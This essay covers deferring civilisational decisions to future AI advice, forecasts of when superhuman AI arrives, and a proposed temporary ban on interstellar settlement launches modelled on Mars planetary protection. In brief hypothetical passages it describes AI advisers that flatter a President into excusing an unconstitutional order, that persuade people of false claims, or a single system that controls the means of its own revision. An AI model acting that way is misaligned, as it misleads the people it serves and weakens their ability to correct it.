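Early work can also change when AI help arrives, what it is like and who receives it. Timing depends partly on administrative matters such as procurement. When MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing, British and American civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the most powerful AI models available to the public. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he expected AI to be running companies well before governments relied on it, partly because of data privacy rules. If officials changed those rules and tried out the systems now, they might get good advice months earlier, which could be a long time when progress is very fast.

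The advice AI systems give depends on what developers train them to do. Suppose developers tell a system to obey both the US Constitution and the President, and the President orders something that may be unconstitutional. Somebody has to decide in advance how sure the system must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. A flattering system might help the President find an excuse, while one with a different character might tell him the order is probably illegal.

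The AI Futures Project, a small research organisation that writes AI forecasts and scenarios, warns that successful alignment could leave a handful of people, or even one, in control of the world's only army of superintelligences. The warning appears in *AI 2040: Plan A*, the project's July 2026 proposal for avoiding such outcomes, as reported in Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). Wider access to AI help could let users check one another, but it could also enable somebody to build a biological weapon, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want broad access with dangerous knowledge held back.

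MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people should defer much of this work. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, chemists who search for new drugs by hand today will make a difference only until it does. Nanotechnology and technology for shaping people's preferences will probably come late, so preparing for them now has limited value. MacAskill and Moorhouse would still like a few people to become experts in them, in case these technologies affect other problems sooner.

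### Whether people could trust advice on values

Deferral also depends on people being able to recognise good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems could earn trust by answering hard questions whose answers people can later verify, and that people might then trust them on more controversial subjects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters already match or beat the best humans on standard checkable questions, such as who will win an election.

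But their skill did not carry over to a closely related task. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse. Newer ones have probably improved, though the experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought they were still behind the best human forecasters. If a good record on elections is weak evidence of skill at conditional forecasting, it is even weaker evidence of good judgment in population ethics, where no later event will show who was right.

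People can still check parts of a moral argument. MacAskill has developed a theory he calls the *saturation view*, on which variety is valuable in itself and each further copy of the same kind of life adds less value. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he says ChatGPT helped him formalise mathematics beyond his training. Mathematicians can check that work. But the theory implies that further suffering of a kind that already exists matters only up to a limit, however many beings it affects, and no proof can show whether people should accept that.

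Asking several systems helps only if they can make different mistakes. Suppose three systems each give the right answer to a yes-or-no question 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and all three agree, they are right about 98 per cent of the time:

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 0.98.

If the models learned from the same text and always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds no evidence, and the figure stays at 80 per cent. Developers train today's models on largely the same writing, including its moral blind spots.

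People could also insist on following each argument themselves, but a system may persuade them even when it is wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent for a couple of months. That was a good result because the theories were false, as the experimenters already knew. People could test a moral adviser by having it argue for claims already known to be false. If it persuaded people of those claims nearly as often as it persuaded them of its moral conclusions, their agreement with the moral conclusions would be poor evidence for them.

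Others may refuse good advice because they know how persuasive AI can be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 58 per cent of experts expected AI to make Americans better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among the public, 37 per cent expected this, while 39 per cent expected AI to make people worse at such decisions. An elected government that follows its AI advisers may have to answer to voters who distrust those advisers.

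### Whether the adviser's character settles the question

Even an honest adviser has to start with some dispositions. MacAskill places AI systems on a spectrum from doing whatever the user wants, like a hammer, to having goals entirely of their own. He favours systems in between, which would have broad and uncontroversial *prosocial drives*, such as encouraging users to consider other people, but would not promote a particular moral view.

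This works better for everyday conduct than for the choice between 10 billion very happy people and 200 billion mildly happy ones, which totalists and critical-level theorists may rank in opposite order. If developers train an adviser to assume that every life worth living makes the world better, they have largely chosen the larger population already, perhaps without noticing. A perfectly obedient adviser doesn't avoid the problem, because its user's assumptions would then decide the choice.

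MacAskill expects many people to gradually hand over decisions to AI advisers, because they have no strong views and come to trust the advice. A few people inside AI companies could therefore influence the outcome of a worldwide reflection before it begins. He also thinks the character of today's AI systems may set a precedent for superintelligence.

Developers can reduce this influence by having the adviser show how its recommendation changes with its assumptions. An adviser could report that the smaller population is better if the critical level is above about half a unit of welfare, and leave people to argue about the level. Consulting systems that different organisations had trained on different principles could also help. The advice still wouldn't be neutral, because somebody has to decide which assumptions to vary and which principles to include. But if people can retrain or replace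 the system, they can still revise the choice of its character. The danger is greatest when a single system advises everyone and also controls the means of changing it.

### A test for sorting decisions

The replies to deferral suggest three questions to ask about any decision:

1. Is it irreversible?
2. Will people have to make it before trustworthy help arrives?
3. Would delay close an option?

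If a decision is reversible and the option will stay open, people can experiment or wait. If it is irreversible but can be delayed without closing an option, they should wait for help from superintelligence. If they must decide before that help comes, they should choose the version that is easiest to correct. If delay would close an option, they should act early, but settle only what is needed to keep it open.

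| Decision | Irreversible? | Before the help? | Does delay close an option? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which theory of population ethics should guide star settlement | Yes, once fleets leave | No, if nobody launches | No, if nobody launches | Leave until after |
| Whether the United States and China will share power | Less so with a review date | Yes | Yes | Settle before |
| What rights digital minds should have | Depends on the right | Yes, for the first such minds | Possibly | Settle a minimum before, and leave the rest |

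Population ethics is a good candidate for deferral as long as some temporary agreement prevents launches. People can make that agreement without knowing the right theory, but they need to make it early. Power-sharing is a poor candidate for deferral because, although superintelligence might draft a better treaty, one side would by then have little reason to sign it.

Some decisions about digital minds are safer to make early than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest minimal standards for sentient ones, such as being able to express their interests accurately and to refuse tasks for good reasons. A government could introduce these standards and revise them later. Giving digital minds the vote is far riskier, because a majority created by copying could block any attempt to reverse the decision. Granting no protection is also risky, because businesses that came to depend on unprotected minds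 would resist later reform.

The answers will seldom be certain. Suppose people would choose well 60 per cent of the time if they chose today, and 95 per cent of the time if they waited for advice, but only 30 per cent of the time if the best option closed before the advice came. They should wait if the chance that the best option closes is below about 54 per cent. If leaders would follow the advice only half the time, and otherwise choose as well as they would today, the limit falls to about 37 per cent. Waiting is therefore less attractive when leaders are likely to ignore the advice, even if the advice is excellent.

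### How long the earlier stage may last

The newest forecasts differ by decades on how much time is left for the decisions to be settled before superintelligence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also puts the chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress much.

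Their main new evidence came from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and it has not published all the data behind its estimate, according to Head Topics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」* (2026), a Japanese news report.

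The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed quickly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November update, even the fastest of the team's models put the chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer below 4 per cent. That surprise is evidence of faster progress, but it also counts against the model, which they still use for part of the new forecast. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

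The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

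Part of the gap comes from the conditions in the panel's question, which includes a limit on cost, requires most panellists to agree, and allows for governments or companies slowing things down. Wording alone can move a date by decades. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date for a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the date for full automation of every occupation was 2098. Still, the AI Futures Project expects AI that beats top experts, a standard of ability at least as hard as the panel's, so most of the gap is probably a real disagreement about the pace of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that even within the panel, differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in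 forecasts.

Recent experience favours the faster view. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In the panel's own survey, for example, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours. But 18 months is a short record, and forecasting a benchmark is easier than forecasting when AI will replace every office worker.

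Others who expect fast progress are less confident than the AI Futures Project. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Head Topics reports that Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year and has called for a pause. Weighting the AI Futures Project and the panel equally gives about a one in four chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028.

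A one in four chance is enough to affect what the countries should do first. A full treaty on sharing power might take five years to negotiate, so they would do better to start with a short interim agreement. If the panel is right, they will have lost little by starting early. The panel's dates also don't support deferring, since help that arrives in 2050 would come too late for the decisions of the next two decades.

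Companies are unlikely to add much time on their own. Qubit reports that Kokotajlo asked an audience of about a hundred people, around 40 of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead the first company to automate its AI research would be. The typical answer was about three months, and the audience expected the company to give up only a third of that lead for safety. That would give everyone else about one extra month to settle any remaining questions.

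## How to organise an information-gathering phase

An extra month helps only people who already know what they need to find out and who will decide at the end of it. If every spacefaring country promised to send out no settlement fleets for 20 years and did nothing else, they would know little more at the end than at the beginning, and the most impatient of them would be better prepared to launch. A delay becomes an information-gathering phase when it has five parts:

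1. a list of questions whose answers would change the choice;
2. limits on the few actions that would close the choice;
3. methods of study that suit the questions;
4. a rule for ending;
5. a body entitled to decide.

The list of questions comes first because information is useful only if it could change the choice. For each question, the participants should write down beforehand which answers would lead them to launch and which would lead them to wait. This makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

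The limits on what people may do during the phase should cover as little as possible, because a longer list of forbidden actions needs a more powerful enforcer. The participants should agree on the rule for ending the phase before the results come in, because financial interests will tend to bias judgments about whether more study is needed. Researchers whose jobs depend on the phase will tend to favour extending it, and companies that sell rockets will tend to favour ending it.

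Without a body entitled to decide, each government would act on its own reading of the evidence. Suppose settlement would turn out badly, and each of ten governments independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would go well. If any of them may launch alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If six must agree, the chance of a launch falls to about one in 7,000. Bostrom and two colleagues call the danger of letting anyone act alone the *unilateralist's curse*.

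### Four methods of study

| Method | What it suits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Questions about values, and contradictions within a plan | Nobody may think of the decisive fact |
| Forecasting and modelling | Questions with known mechanisms, such as how much energy an attack would take | Predictions about societies, and anything the modellers leave out |
| Small reversible trials | Whether a particular device or rule works | Effects that appear late, or only at full scale |
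| Many communities living differently | Which ways of life people choose once they can compare several | Communities that harm outsiders or trap their members |

People can start deliberating and modelling at once, because both take few resources and change little in the world. Trials and communities take more resources, but they can reveal things nobody had thought to ask about.

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of variety in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that since people make mistakes about how to live, society should allow "different experiments of living" and let practice show what each is worth, as long as the people involved don't injure others. He extended this to ways of life he disliked, such as polygamy among the Mormons of Utah. He thought it was a step backwards but opposed using force to end it, provided that the Mormons attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members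 leave.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", in which a government changes one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance, and compares the results with what it expected. A government that replaces everything at once can't learn this way, because if harvests fail the next year, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Popper also argued that rebuilding a whole society takes so long and upsets so many people that the government ends up silencing complaints, which were its best evidence of what was going wrong.

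The philosopher Robert Nozick applied the idea to whole communities in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that one community could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor. He proposed a *framework for utopia*, in which groups may found whatever communities they like, nobody has to join one, and anyone may leave. A central authority stops communities from attacking one another and enforces the right to leave. Nozick contrasted *design*, working out the best society on paper, with *filtering*, trying many societies and abandoning the ones people find worse. He thought filtering suited people who can't say beforehand exactly what they are looking for.

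Popper's method needs somebody to measure results against a prediction, while Nozick's needs only people who can compare communities and move between them. Their moves show what they like, though, which may differ from what is right. Women's suffrage in the United States spread partly through local trials. Wyoming Territory gave women the vote in 1869 and Utah Territory in 1870, half a century before a constitutional amendment covered the whole country. The trials were also reversible, and Congress ended Utah's in 1887 by taking the vote away from women there.

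Star settlement fits Nozick's framework badly. Leaving a settlement might take decades of travel, and children born there would never have chosen to live there. The framework is also a single set of rules that somebody has to enforce on every community, so people would have to choose it without trying the alternatives.

### When there is only one civilisation

Humanity as a whole cannot watch a neighbour try something first, as Wyoming's neighbours could. A trial usually has to be small to be reversible, so it can miss effects that appear only at full scale. Suppose any two independent settlements have a one in 1,000 chance of going to war with each other in a given century. Five settlements make 10 pairs, so the chance of at least one war during a century-long trial is about 1 per cent. A hundred settlements make 4,950 pairs, which raises the chance to about 99 per cent. A peaceful trial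 with five settlements would therefore be weak evidence that a hundred could live in peace.

The length of a trial causes a similar difficulty, because 50 years of success can't rule out a constitution that would very likely fail within a thousand. Suppose 20 communities live under a proposed constitution for 50 years and none collapses, which provides 1,000 community-years of evidence. A constitution with a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of collapse would have a 5 per cent chance of passing that test (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and the same chance of holding one civilisation together for a thousand years.

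Governments can reduce the problem of scale by growing a trial in stages. If they double the number of settlements at each stage and stop at the first sign of trouble, they will discover a new problem before the system is more than twice the size at which that problem begins. This works only if the problem appears quickly and governments can still shrink the system.

Some trials can also imitate conditions far from Earth. To see how people behave when help is years away, designers could hold back every message to and from a habitat in the asteroid belt for four years. The imitation would be incomplete, because the residents would still know that a rescue ship could reach them within months.

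Small trials are usually better at rejecting designs than at approving them. If a test probe fails to respond to a recall order near Neptune, nobody should trust it near another star, but a probe that responds may still fail after a century of radiation damage. Small trials can also wrongly reject designs that only work at scale. For example, a telephone network with three users would have looked like a failure.

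### Keeping Mars clean enough to study

For over 60 years, scientists have run something close to an information-gathering phase to protect Mars from microbes carried by spacecraft. If bacteria from Earth spread there before anyone had looked for life, biologists might never know whether the organisms they found were Martian. Solar Views records that an international committee met in May 1958, seven months after the first satellite was launched, to draft a code of conduct for lunar and planetary exploration. The work then passed to the international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR).

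The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman turned the aim into arithmetic, in a paper that informed COSPAR's meeting in Florence in May 1964 and appeared in print a year later. They wanted a 99.9 per cent chance of completing 1,200 biological experiments on Mars before contaminating it. They imagined 60 landers, with about 20 experiments each, and 30 spacecraft that would fly past or orbit the planet. Let *L* be the number of landings, *r* the average number of living microbes that each lander releases, and *g* the chance that a released microbe grows and spreads. Let *n* be the number of flybys and orbiters and *i* the chance that one of them crashes. The chance of contamination is then roughly

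L × r × g + n × i.

If 60 landings share the whole allowance of 1 in 1,000, each is allowed about a 1 in 60,000 chance of contaminating Mars. Sagan and Coleman guessed that *g* was 1 per cent, so a lander would be allowed a 1 in 600 chance of releasing a living microbe.

Sagan and Coleman's published limit was much stricter, at about 1 in 5,000. They had reserved half the allowance for flybys and orbiters, and they expected most experiments to fail. *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, which grew out of a NASA meeting in December 1965, objects that their assumptions implied an absurd number of missions, with about 670 landings needed for 1,200 successful experiments. It also points out that they used the wrong base for their logarithms, and that the correct limit on those assumptions was about 1 in 13,000. It gives a limit of nearly 2 in 1,000 for a more realistic 30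 landers. A 2,000-pound lander made entirely of garden soil could meet that limit if engineers heated it long enough to reduce the number of spores by a factor of 10¹⁵.

COSPAR's 1964 standard came from a study group in Florence that included Sagan. According to *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967), each member present gave his best estimate of every quantity, and the group discussed the results until it settled on a figure. Under the standard, according to the history in the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, any craft meant to land on a planet or enter its atmosphere had to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a single living organism, and an unsterilised flyby or orbiter could have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of crashing. In 1969 COSPAR added an overall limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of contaminating a planet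 during the *period of biological exploration*, then defined as 1968 to 1988, and divided this allowance among the spacefaring nations.

Critics wanted to abandon the standard almost at once. Some argued that microbes inside a spacecraft would rarely escape or grow. Others argued that Soviet spacecraft might have contaminated Mars already, which would make everyone else's care pointless. Sagan and colleagues replied that a single microbe dividing once a month could match the population of Earth's soil in less than ten years if nothing limited its growth, and that microbes might escape in ways nobody had thought of. They therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to relax the rules. But caution can also lose information, because a mission that fails or never flies collects no data. Steg and Cornell counted both kinds of loss in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*,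 and their results suggested that the quarantine might be too strict.

The least certain number was *g*, which nobody could measure. According to the National Academies, estimates of it varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. Counting the microbes on a spacecraft was not much easier. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) reports that a capsule like those of the Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, might have held 100,000 microbes or a billion. The difference changed the sterilisation time by more than 20 hours.

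In 1984 COSPAR replaced its calculations with categories based on a mission's destination and type. In 1992 the US National Research Council judged that terrestrial microbes had almost no chance of growing on Mars, and COSPAR relaxed the rules for landers that don't look for life. Such a lander could carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, while one that looked for living organisms could carry about 30. In 2002 COSPAR added stricter rules for *special regions*, where liquid water might allow terrestrial life to spread. COSPAR (2024) replaced "requirements" with "guidelines" that space agencies may tailor to a mission, and COSPAR (2026) introduced a unified policy for icy worlds.

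Planetary protection rules are starting to use probabilities again. On 29 September 2026, COSPAR's panel on planetary protection endorsed an optional route for Mars missions (Cowing, 2026, *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*). A mission could qualify by modelling its own contamination risk and showing that it was at most 1 in 10,000 over 50 years. COSPAR's governing bureau still had to approve the change. Without waiting for that approval, NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, ordered the agency to adopt the same figure immediately as a baseline, except for missions that search for life (reproduced in Cowing, 2026, *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*).

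Isaacman describes this as a return to the original limit, but the 1964 resolution limited the chance that a lander carried an organism, while the new limit covers the chance of contamination. If only 1 per cent of released microbes would grow, the 1964 standard kept the chance of contamination to one in a million per lander, so the new limit of 1 in 10,000 is about 100 times looser. The new limit also applies to each mission separately, with no shared total. Sixty missions at 1 in 10,000 would add up to about 6 in 1,000, six times the total allowed in 1969.

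The policy has not been expensive. בליזובסקי (2026), in *לקראת משימות מאוישות*, cites a European Space Agency estimate that protective measures account for up to about 5 per cent of the cost of the Rosalind Franklin rover mission, and less than 1 per cent for an orbiter. The policy has also changed in response to evidence, as an information-gathering phase should.

Its weakness is that it has restricted actions much more successfully than it has produced answers. Instead of 1,200 biological experiments, Mars has had only a handful that tested directly for living microbes, all on the two Viking landers. The 20-year period of biological exploration became a 50-year period that restarts with each launch, so it never ends while missions continue. A crewed landing might end the phase anyway, because every astronaut carries trillions of microbes that nobody can sterilise.

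The planetary scientist Chris McKay has proposed a different safeguard, which is to make exploration of other planets "biologically reversible". Space.com's *Scientist: Keep Mars Pristine* explains that sunlight on Mars kills exposed microbes within minutes, while shielded ones might lie dormant for a long time. To undo contamination from past missions, people would therefore have to recover the parts of old landers and expose them to the sun. If every mission were planned with such a clean-up in mind, explorers could learn about a planet by visiting it and still decide later to remove the microbes they had brought.

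### A temporary agreement on interstellar launches

A similar agreement could hold back settlement probes. *How to make the future better* suggests that any new space law could allow travel beyond the Solar System only with international agreement, or for purposes that inspectors have verified as scientific. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids states from claiming territory in space, but its drafters weren't thinking of self-replicating probes. The Belfer Center describes the legal foundation for today's competition in space as outdated.

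A fuller version of the clause would ban claiming ownership of anything around another star. It would also ban launching any craft that could leave the Solar System and either found a settlement or build copies of itself. It would have allowed Voyager 1, which is leaving the Solar System but can do neither. The parties would also agree on what they wanted to learn.

| Question | How to study it | Answer that favours launching | Answer that favours waiting |
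|---|---|---|---|
| Would a probe obey its senders after centuries? | Recall tests inside the Solar System, with artificial delays | Rival teams try to make test probes disobey, and fail | Some copies ignore orders |
| Would settlements stay at peace? | Historical comparison, and habitats that grow in stages | Serious disputes stay rare as numbers double | Disputes grow much faster than the number of settlements |
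| Which future populations would be good? | Deliberation among people with different moral views | Most views accept a common plan | The views rank the plans in opposite order |

Some answers would affect how people should settle the stars more than when they should do it. If star systems turn out to be easy to defend, the parties should agree on a fair way to divide them before anyone leaves. If attacking is easy, they need a way to stop one settlement from conquering the rest.

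*Permitted research* would include telescopes, simulations, habitats anywhere in the Solar System and lightweight probes that carry only instruments. This exemption needs policing because countries could use research as a pretext. After the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, Japan killed thousands of whales under scientific permits. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme was not for the purposes of scientific research. Scientists from rival countries should therefore approve each interstellar mission and inspect its cargo.

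*Verification* should concentrate on machines that can launch probes at very high speed, because such a launch would leave other parties almost no time to respond and still arrive first. A country might launch a slower probe unnoticed, since accelerating one kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes only about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or two minutes of the world's electricity output. But that probe would need 100 years to reach a star ten light years away, while one travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would need about ten. If the other parties noticed the slower launch, they would have nearly 90 years to send a faster probe that still arrived first, ignoring the time it takes to speed up and slow down.

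The *expiry date* could fall 20 years after the agreement takes effect. MacAskill quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years, so that the dead do not rule the living. He also suggests measuring the period by the amount of computation done, because AI systems might fit centuries of research into a few years. The parties could set a fixed date and also hold a review as soon as AI systems had completed an agreed amount of research. Negotiations on a permanent settlement should start well before the deadline. Intelsat's negotiations began five years into its interim agreements, and the definitive agreements came into force four years later.

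At the deadline the agreement would lapse unless seven of its ten parties (to take a round number) held a *renewal vote* and chose ten more years. It could also end early under any of three conditions:

- seven parties vote that they have satisfactory answers to the listed questions;
- astronomers confirm a threat that would make the Solar System uninhabitable;
- inspectors confirm that somebody has launched a forbidden craft, in which case the others are free to respond.

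A false alarm under the last condition could start the race the agreement was meant to prevent, so several inspectorates should have to confirm the launch separately.

The assembly that votes should not employ the scientists who report on the questions. It also needs more authority than COSPAR has. Isaacman directed NASA staff to consult COSPAR "without presuming commitments or timelines", and COSPAR cannot make them do more.

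Governments might accept these limits more readily if the limits did not apply at first, because governments would then give up nothing they can do today. MacAskill suggests agreements that take effect only once a stated condition is met, such as the space economy growing to 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

### Whether a leading country would keep to it

MacAskill expects restraint to be easier between rivals who watch each other and face the same choice repeatedly, because each can respond to a breach by doing the same. This works for building power stations or launchers. But an interstellar launch may happen only once, and if it is fast enough, nobody can respond afterwards, so inspectors have to catch violators while they are still building.

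Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 3 a year to a country, and each year counts 95 per cent as much as the one before. Keeping it for ever is then worth 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60. A country that secretly builds a launcher and gets a fleet away gains 100. If inspectors catch it first, its rivals stop cooperating and it gets only 1 a year, worth 20 in all. If building takes five years and inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding the launcher each year, they will find it in time in 83 per cent of cases (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). Leaving aside the years the attempt takes, cheating is worth

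0.17 × 100 + 0.83 × 20 ≈ 34,

and the country should keep its word. But if automated factories could build the launcher in one year, inspectors would find it only 30 per cent of the time. Cheating would then be worth 76, and the agreement would probably collapse. Inspectors need a better than even chance of finding the launcher in time, so they would have to improve as fast as industry does.

The agreement would face a different danger if the United States used its lead in rockets to keep others out of space. In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), a podcast episode from November, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how rivals might respond, for example with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to exclude others but hold back from using it. Even if he is right, later governments would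 also have to hold back. If there were a 5 per cent chance in each presidential term that the government stopped doing so, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 years would be about 23 per cent.

A large American lead would also make restraint easier to arrange, since only one country would have to hold back at first. American companies already need a government licence to launch, and Congress could add the interstellar clause to the licence conditions. It would be harder to persuade a country to accept limits that would still bind it once it no longer needed anyone's cooperation. As with sharing power after AGI, the best time to ask is before the leading country is sure it will win.

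That time may not have passed. CNN's *‘The most complicated launch campaign ever’* reported in October 2026 that Starship, the rocket behind the forecast of American dominance, was still in development and had only recently made its first orbital test flight. In May an explosion had destroyed the Florida launch site of Blue Origin, SpaceX's American competitor. Being able to lift cargo into orbit is also far short of being able to launch probes to other stars, though Forethought lists ways an early lead could grow, such as taking scarce orbital slots and building in space with material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth.

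### Ending by date, by evidence or by consent

A fixed date is the simplest rule for ending the phase, but the parties can easily keep extending it. In 1842 the British prime minister Robert Peel brought back income tax for three years, and Parliament has renewed it ever since. If nobody can move the date, the phase ends whether or not it is still useful. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, of up to five years. The two countries used it in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

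Ending the phase on the basis of evidence seems to fit its purpose better, but it gives interested parties a motive to manipulate the evidence. Suppose the ban ends when a study shows that probes are safe, and a study of unsafe probes has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly giving that result. If the probes were unsafe, a company that paid for 20 independent studies would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one favourable result (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The parties can prevent this by deciding beforehand how many studies will count and publishing all of them. They can do less about a number like *g*. Honest experts gave estimates of it ten orders of magnitude apart, so an interested party could pick whichever expert it liked.

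People may also ignore the evidence when it arrives. When the International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling, it promised to review the ban by 1990 using the best scientific advice. Scientists worked out a method for setting safe catches, and the commission accepted it in 1994. But the ban stayed because lifting it requires a three-quarters majority vote. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

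Requiring every party's consent fails when one party uses its veto, and which party can do so depends on what happens without agreement. If the ban continues until every party votes to end it, one cautious party can keep it for ever, as in the endless reflection that Hanson fears, whereas if it lapses unless every party votes to renew it, one impatient party can end it.

The agreement on launches combines the rules. It ends on a set date by default, but evidence can end it sooner and the parties can consent to extend it. Requiring only seven votes out of ten may make extension too easy, so the parties could require one more vote for each successive extension. In the table, each party has a 90 per cent chance of supporting renewal, and the parties vote independently.

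| Renewal | Votes needed out of ten | Chance of passing | Chance that the agreement gets this far and passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 99% | 99% |
| Second | 8 | 93% | 92% |
| Third | 9 | 74% | 68% |
| Fourth | 10 | 35% | 24% |

This would make permanent extension very unlikely, but from the fourth renewal onwards any single party could end the ban on interstellar launches for everyone. Ending the ban ten years too early would be worse than extending it ten years too long, because the parties can still launch after a delay but nobody can recall a fast fleet. The parties could therefore keep the requirement at nine votes from the third renewal onwards. The agreement would then have about an even chance of getting through the fourth renewal, and blocking it would take two parties.
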